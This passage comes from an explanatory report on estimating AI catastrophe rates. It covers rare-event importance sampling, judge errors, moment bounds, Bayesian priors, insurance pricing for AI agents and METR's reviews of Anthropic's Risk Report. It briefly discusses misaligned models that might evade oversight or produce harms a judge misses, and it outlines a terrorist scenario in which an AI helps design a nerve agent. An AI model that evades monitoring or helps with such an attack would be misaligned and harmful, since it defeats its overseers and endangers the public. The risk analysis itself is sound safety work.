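The importance-sampling estimate is a sample mean, and its ingredients are weights instead of severities. It can therefore suffer from the same problem as the mean of 20 harms. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split its variance into two parts. If P is the true failure probability and s is the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, then

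$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1-s}{s} + \frac{D}{s}\right)$$

where D is the variance of the failing outputs' weights divided by the square of their mean. The first part shrinks as the proposal fails more often. The second is zero in the example above, where all weights were equal. If D were 10 instead, the standard error from 500 outputs would rise from 13 to 47 percent.

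D can easily be much larger, because the weight of an output is the product of one factor per token (a word or word fragment), so small differences between the two models multiply over a long answer. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2, and D is about 54 if the weights are lognormal. If the standard deviation per token is 0.2, D is about 9 million. Lognormal weights aren't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but when D is that large, no practical sample would give a reliable mean.

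Weights can also have a true power-law tail. Suppose the real model's failures and the proposal's differ only in length. The real model ends a failing answer after each token with a probability of 1 percent, and the proposal with a probability of 5 percent, so the failures average 100 and 20 tokens. The weights then have a tail index of

$$\xi = \frac{\log(0.99/0.95)}{\log(1/0.95)} \approx 0.80$$

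and an infinite variance. A limit of 1,000 tokens per answer makes the variance finite, just as a limit on total harm did for severities, and it is about as little help. Even if every output from the proposal were a failure, a standard error of 10 percent would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ outputs.

A typical estimate would still look reasonable. The longest of 500 failures sampled from this proposal would usually have about 130 tokens, so the estimate would miss longer failures, which make up a little over a quarter of the true probability. Occasionally, a very long failure would appear and make the estimate far too high.

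Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling was usually accurate but sometimes far off. On 12 failure rates for complete functions, its median error was a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.4 for the extrapolation. But its estimates ranged from 0.013 to 11 times the directly counted rate, and four of the 12 were wrong by more than a factor of three, compared with two for the extrapolation. In all four cases, a large share of the real model's failures took forms that didn't appear in the sample.

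In another experiment, the proposal was further from the real model and so failed more often. The median error stayed at a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. With the previous proposal, 99 percent of that estimate had come from a single piece of code, which was missing from the new sample. Removing the largest of the 20 artificial incidents had a similar effect on the moment fit.

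A tester can't rely on the observed weights to detect the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that the proposal rarely produces the failures with the largest weights, so a sample usually leaves them out and its variance looks small. Moment matching has the same weakness when a sample misses the largest severities.

The paper's own method repeatedly adjusts the proposal distribution to produce more failures while keeping the importance weights from spreading too far. The paper tests it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, using two small models, GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after counting the computation used to build the proposal distribution.

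With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within about a factor of 16 of the truth, on average. Yang and colleagues chose this measure over mean squared error because rare, huge errors dominate mean squared error, and a limited number of trials may miss them. They picked events whose true probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of certain tokens. The results show that the arithmetic can work at 1 in a billion, but they are not measurements of harmful behaviour at that level.

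Other methods don't use weights, but they still have to find the failures. Dorman and colleagues start from one output and repeatedly change parts of it to move step by step towards the rare event. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this approach found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### From a flagged output to a catastrophe

Suppose one of these methods gives a precise probability that a judge flags an output. If the judge misses no real failures, the catastrophe rate is

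$$N \times P(\text{flag}) \times P(\text{real failure} \mid \text{flag}) \times P(X > c \mid \text{real failure})$$

where N is again the number of queries per year, X the harm and c the level that counts as a catastrophe. Testing can estimate the second factor for a given set of queries. The others need different evidence.

Real queries may differ from test queries in ways that raise P(flag). Jones and colleagues assumed that both came from the same distribution, but note that attackers adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the highest risk among unseen queries, but they had randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test set and the set representing deployment, so the unseen queries closely resembled the tested ones. Attackers can also repeat a query, and one that works on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance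 of working at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Judge errors matter more as failures become rarer. If the true failure rate is 1 in a million and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, there are about 100 false flags for every real one. If each query is sampled 10,000 times, the same judge would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of queries whose answers are all harmless. The shares of requests with at least one harmful answer in Angell and colleagues' experiment are therefore sensitive to even a tiny error rate. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates the probability of a flag whether or not the flag is right.

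Even an automatic test that runs the code can count safe programs as failures. For two of the failure rates in Reichherzer and colleagues' study, all 13 failures in the direct counts were programs that used the safe way of reading a file but failed the security test because they didn't handle one error message. Missed failures would make the rate too low, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that a judge doesn't recognize.

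The last factor is the least certain, and sampling more outputs gives no information about it. In most of Jones and colleagues' tests on dangerous substances, a failure meant that the model wrote one particular sentence. For such a sentence to contribute to a catastrophe, someone would have to be willing to act on it, and then obtain materials, avoid mistakes and escape detection. A model that acts on its own could cause damage in fewer steps, but how much would still depend on what it had access to and how quickly someone stopped it.

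A service that answers a billion queries a day, with one output in a million flagged and one flag in five real, would have 73,000 real failures a year. A catastrophe would occur about every 14 years if one in a million of those failures led to one, or about every 14,000 years if one in a billion did. The test results would be identical in both cases, so choosing between the two figures requires knowing the tail of the severity distribution.

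## Adding bounds, priors and scenarios when data are few

Neither incident reports nor model tests determine the tail of the severity distribution, so an analyst who states a catastrophe rate has to add something that isn't in the data. The least demanding addition seems to be a mathematical inequality that holds for every distribution.

### Bounds that need the true moments

Markov's inequality uses only the mean. For a harm X that can't be negative,

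$$P(X > c) \le \frac{E[X]}{c}$$

If the mean harm is $1 million, at most 1 percent of incidents can exceed $100 million, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above $1 million.

Cantelli's inequality, used earlier, also takes the variance into account, and it follows from Markov's. Write m for the mean and v for the variance. If X is above c, then for any t ≥ 0 the square of X − m + t is above the square of c − m + t. Applying Markov's inequality to that square gives

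$$P(X > c) \le \frac{v + t^2}{(c - m + t)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when t = v/(c − m), where it equals v/(v + (c − m)²). No smaller bound holds without further assumptions, because some distributions with only two possible values come arbitrarily close to this one.

Calculated from the sample mean and variance of the 20 artificial incidents, this "limit" is about 7 in 100,000 for a harm above 1,000 units. The true value is nearly 14 times higher. The theorem requires the true variance, which is infinite here, so it gives no limit.

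Markov's formula with the sample mean gives 0.4 percent, which is above the truth only by luck, because the true mean is infinite too. If the tail index ξ were 2 instead of 1, a list of 20 incidents spaced in the same way would have a mean of about 48. The formula's limit on the probability of a harm above a million units would then be about one-fifteenth of the true probability.

A sample can't provide an upper limit on the true mean either. Suppose one incident in 1,000 causes some enormous harm H and the rest are like those on the list. About 98 percent of lists of 20 incidents would contain no such incident, yet these rare incidents add H/1,000 to the mean, and H can be as large as we like. The analyst has to assume a maximum harm to rule this out.

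The earlier cap of a billion units, or $100 trillion, makes both Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities valid. The true mean is then 20.7, and Markov's upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 48, about 21 times the true probability. The true variance is about 2 billion, which gives a Cantelli limit of 99.95 percent. The inequalities are therefore nearly useless even when the true moments are known, and the limit they give from the sample's moments is false.

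### A prior on the catastrophe rate

Bayesian methods add a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to produce an updated distribution, the posterior.

For a Poisson rate λ, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

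and whose mean is a/b. If k catastrophes happen in T years, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its mean is

$$\frac{a + k}{b + T}$$

The prior therefore works like an imaginary record of a catastrophes in b years, which the analyst adds to the real one.

Suppose that five years have passed without a catastrophe. The table gives the results for three priors that an analyst could defend.

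| Prior | a | b | Posterior mean per year | Rate exceeded with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Jeffreys prior | ½ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| About one catastrophe a century | 1 | 100 | 0.0095 | 0.029 |

Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior when they want to assume little, because it gives equivalent answers whether they work with the rate or, say, its logarithm. Here it gives an estimate of one catastrophe every 10 years, while the prior in the last row gives one every 105 years. After five years without a catastrophe, that analyst's estimate fell by only 5 percent, from 0.01 to 0.0095 per year, so nearly all of it came from the prior.

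Even the two priors that sound neutral give estimates that differ by a factor of two. More data would resolve the disagreement between priors only slowly. The Jeffreys and once-a-century estimates would become equal only after 100 years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened in the sixth year, they would rise to 0.25 and 0.019 a year, which still differ by a factor of 13.

### A prior on the tail index

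To use the smaller incidents as well, an analyst can put a prior on ξ instead of on the rate of catastrophes. This is easy if the severities follow the power law of the artificial example with a known scale. The logarithm of 1 + X then has an exponential distribution with mean ξ, and a gamma prior on 1/ξ again works like extra data, in this case a set of imaginary incidents.

With no imaginary incidents, the posterior probability of a catastrophe is about 1 in 410, compared with 1 in 1,100 from the single best-fitting tail index ξ. The posterior is higher because it averages over all plausible values of ξ, and the heavier tails raise the average more than the lighter ones lower it.

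The analyst could also borrow a value of ξ from hazards with longer records. Earlier sections reported a ξ of roughly 0.6 for large Danish fire claims and 1.35 for cyber events that hit several organisations. The analyst could, for example, give the borrowed value the same weight as 20 incidents.

| Borrowed tail index | Probability of a catastrophe | Average wait at 10 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
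| None | 1 in 410 | 41 years |
| 0.6, from fires | 1 in 2,700 | 270 years |
| 1.35, from cyber events | 1 in 250 | 25 years |

The true wait is 100 years. Choosing fires rather than cyber events as the model for AI changes the estimated wait by a factor of 11, and the 20 incidents provide little evidence about which choice is right.

Borrowing a tail index from another hazard is easiest to defend when that hazard produces its largest losses in the same way as AI failures. A defect in a widely used AI model is more like a fault in software that thousands of firms share than like a warehouse fire, which favours the cyber figure. But that figure describes a weighted count of victims, while the catastrophe threshold is in dollars. If losses grew only as the square root of the number of victims, a tail index of 1.35 for victims would become about 0.68 for dollars. Neither hazard is a good model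 for someone using an AI system to make a weapon.

The prior's width matters as much as its centre. A standard error from one set of fire claims measures uncertainty about the tail of fire losses but doesn't account for how far AI losses might differ from them. The spread among several hazards is a better guide to the width, and the estimates of ξ in earlier sections ranged from about 0.5 to above 1.5. The analyst should also avoid a prior that gives zero probability to all values of ξ above some limit. Data can't overturn that exclusion, so a prior that ruled out ξ above ½ would repeat the main fault of moment matching.

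### Imagining the catastrophes

Historical hazards can't give the rate of a kind of event that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues start from the procedure that US terrorism insurance uses for such events. The government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sends insurers a detailed scenario and asks them to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres northeast.

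*Dark Speculation* proposes extending this to AI and estimating probabilities as well as losses. An agency writes a story about a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The underwriters revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the story, and starts another story.

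Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second. They argue that this produces better estimates than using past events alone, and that it can calm excessive fears, since underwriters may give a vivid scenario a very low probability once they have to examine its steps.

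One of their examples has five steps. A terrorist gains access to an AI system that designs molecules, gets it to suggest toxic compounds that are cheap to make, manufactures a nerve agent in a borrowed laboratory, carries it onto the New York subway, and contaminates 20 cars that 5,000 people then ride in. A good story also includes actions that would have prevented the outcome, so readers can use it to find a safeguard even if nobody trusts the probability assigned to it.

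To get a catastrophe rate from such stories, the analyst adds up their contributions:

$$\text{catastrophe rate} = \sum_s \lambda_s\,P(X_s > c)$$

where λₛ is the yearly rate of scenario s and Xₛ is its harm. Here is an invented example with a threshold of $100 million.

| Scenario | Rate per year | Chance of harm above $100 million | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update to a popular model halts thousands of firms | 0.02 | 50% | 0.0100 |
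| An AI agent corrupts a large bank's records | 0.05 | 4% | 0.0020 |
| Attackers use AI to shut down a power grid | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0009 |

The total is 0.0129 catastrophes per year, or one every 78 years. The faulty-update scenario contributes most of it. If the true rate of faulty updates is ten times higher, the total becomes one every 10 years, and if it is ten times lower, one every 256 years. Unlike a fitted tail index, this breakdown lets a regulator see at once which judgement to question.

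The sum counts some catastrophes twice if scenarios overlap. It also omits events that nobody has imagined, so it would be too low even if the estimate for every listed scenario were perfect. The underwriter must also decide how wide a class of similar attacks each scenario stands for, because a bomb at one street corner on one morning has a probability of practically zero.

The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* doesn't avoid the difficulty of heavy tails either. It allows any severity distribution with a finite mean and a moment-generating function, a formula from which every moment can be derived. This function exists only if all moments are finite, which excludes every power law. An underwriter could still use a heavy-tailed severity distribution for a scenario, but the paper's formal results wouldn't cover it.

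### Insurance prices without claims

Insurers have to price AI risks before they have many claims. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that there are no closed claim histories yet for AI agents (systems that act on their own, for example by editing a database). They set severities by scenario, using documented rules that an insurer could replace once it has claims.

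Their unit of insurance is a single task that an agent carries out for a particular customer, with a log of every action. Deleting a file might cost nothing in a test environment and a great deal in a financial firm. For each task, rules turn the log and the customer's circumstances into a probability of a claim, p, and a severity, S. The expected payment is then

$$L = p\,v\,(1 - \rho)\,E\big[\min(\max(S - D,\,0),\,C)\big]$$

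where D is the deductible, C is the most the policy pays, ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps, and v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss. The premium adds a margin for costs and another based on the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes.

In a simulated portfolio, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 when every customer paid the same price for the same product. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 economic labels they checked. But neither result was tested against a history of real claims, so neither shows whether the rules match real losses.

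The payment limit C keeps the expected payment finite, however heavy the tail of S is. Xu and colleagues' theorem on how much data the pricing needs also assumes that losses have a maximum, B. If the benefit of using the logs stays the same, the number of tasks required grows as B to the fourth power, so doubling B requires 16 times as many tasks. Their method therefore suits capped, routine losses and helps little with the uncapped harm that concerns a regulator.

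Insurers also can't average away shared failures by selling more policies. Suppose a defect in a common model has a 1 percent chance of occurring in a year and would raise the average claim by $1 million. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the average claim stays at about $100,000 per policy, however many policies the insurer sells. The 1 percent is a guess about a scenario. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support for such losses.

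Trout and colleagues think claims data would not solve the pricing problem anyway. They say the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a model based on past claims is always out of date. They recommend that insurers use scores from performance tests instead of claims data, and that reinsurers and regulators commission catastrophe scenarios. In their worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage reduces economic output by several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Counting follow-on losses therefore increases the severity of that scenario by a factor of 20 or more.

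Many of these authors have a commercial interest in the answer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and his co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, although others come from universities and AI developers. Xu and colleagues list only university affiliations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that governments require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that the developers own. Trout discloses his employer and states that it didn't fund the work. Firms that sell insurance benefit if customers believe that the risk is serious and that insurers can price it. Any bias in the price could run either way, since insurers also have a record of charging too little to win customers.

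### Useful numbers and false precision

The argument for estimating the rate from priors and scenarios is that people will make decisions that depend on it anyway. An insurer has to set a premium, and a regulator who permits a system implicitly accepts some rate of catastrophe. Writing the estimate down lets other people see and change its assumptions, which they can't do when a decision rests on an unstated hunch.

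The argument against them is that they look more precise than they are. Suppose an expert's probability for each of the five steps in the subway story could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 12. If the expert is too confident at every step, it is off by a factor of 243. Someone who sees only the final figure, say 1 in 41,000 a year, can't tell how large the error might be. People also keep using figures after the caveats have been forgotten, so a guess that an underwriter made to set one year's premium can end up in a regulation.

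Analysts can avoid false precision by publishing a range instead of leaving out numbers. The range has to include the uncertainty in the prior or scenario, because an interval that covers only sampling error would look more careful than a single number but still overstate the precision.

### Calling the risk low in words

AI developers mostly avoid stating a rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. It first argues that the models probably can't evade the company's oversight, though it lists the possibility that they can as a limitation. It describes risks in words. For example, it calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely".

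Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the document for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training had made them safe or safeguards would stop them. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

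This argument is about mechanism, which gives it an advantage over extrapolating from 20 incidents. A model that can't carry out the necessary steps won't cause the catastrophe, however heavy the tail of past losses. But the argument stops holding when the models improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring it.

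METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar verdict on another part of the same document, which concerns AI systems that automate research. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

Verbal risk ratings avoid false precision but are hard to check. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February and "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold, and no later record of incidents could show either rating was wrong.

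### What a defensible rate statement contains

A stated rate needs a definition of catastrophe, a unit of time or use, and the period that the data cover. It should also show how the answer changes with the assumptions that matter most. For the 20 artificial incidents, the logarithmic fit gives these results:

| Assumption | Average wait for harm above $100 million |
|---|---|
| Best fit (ξ = 0.98), all incidents reported | 110 years |
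| Lower end of the 95% interval (ξ = 0.66) | 3,400 years |
| Upper end of the 95% interval (ξ = 1.61) | 7 years |
| Best fit without the largest incident | 390 years |
| Best fit if only one incident in ten is reported, whatever its severity | 11 years |

The range of tail indices has the largest effect. The analyst also has to state the assumed reporting rate and whether it is the same for mild and severe incidents.

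These results also assume that the analyst knows the scale of the distribution and that one power law covers both small incidents and catastrophes. An analyst reporting a real estimate would have to state both assumptions, and the range would be wider if the scale were estimated from the data. If the analyst used a prior, they should also report the result under at least one other reasonable prior. If the figure came from scenarios, they should list each scenario's contribution, the people who supplied the probabilities, and any stake those people have in the answer.

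A range this wide can still settle some decisions. If a regulator would tolerate at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the system fails under every assumption in the table. If the limit is one in 100 years, the system passes under some assumptions and fails under others, so the regulator can't decide from the data alone. Moment matching on the same 20 incidents gave a single estimate of one catastrophe in 44,000 years, which would have met both limits.
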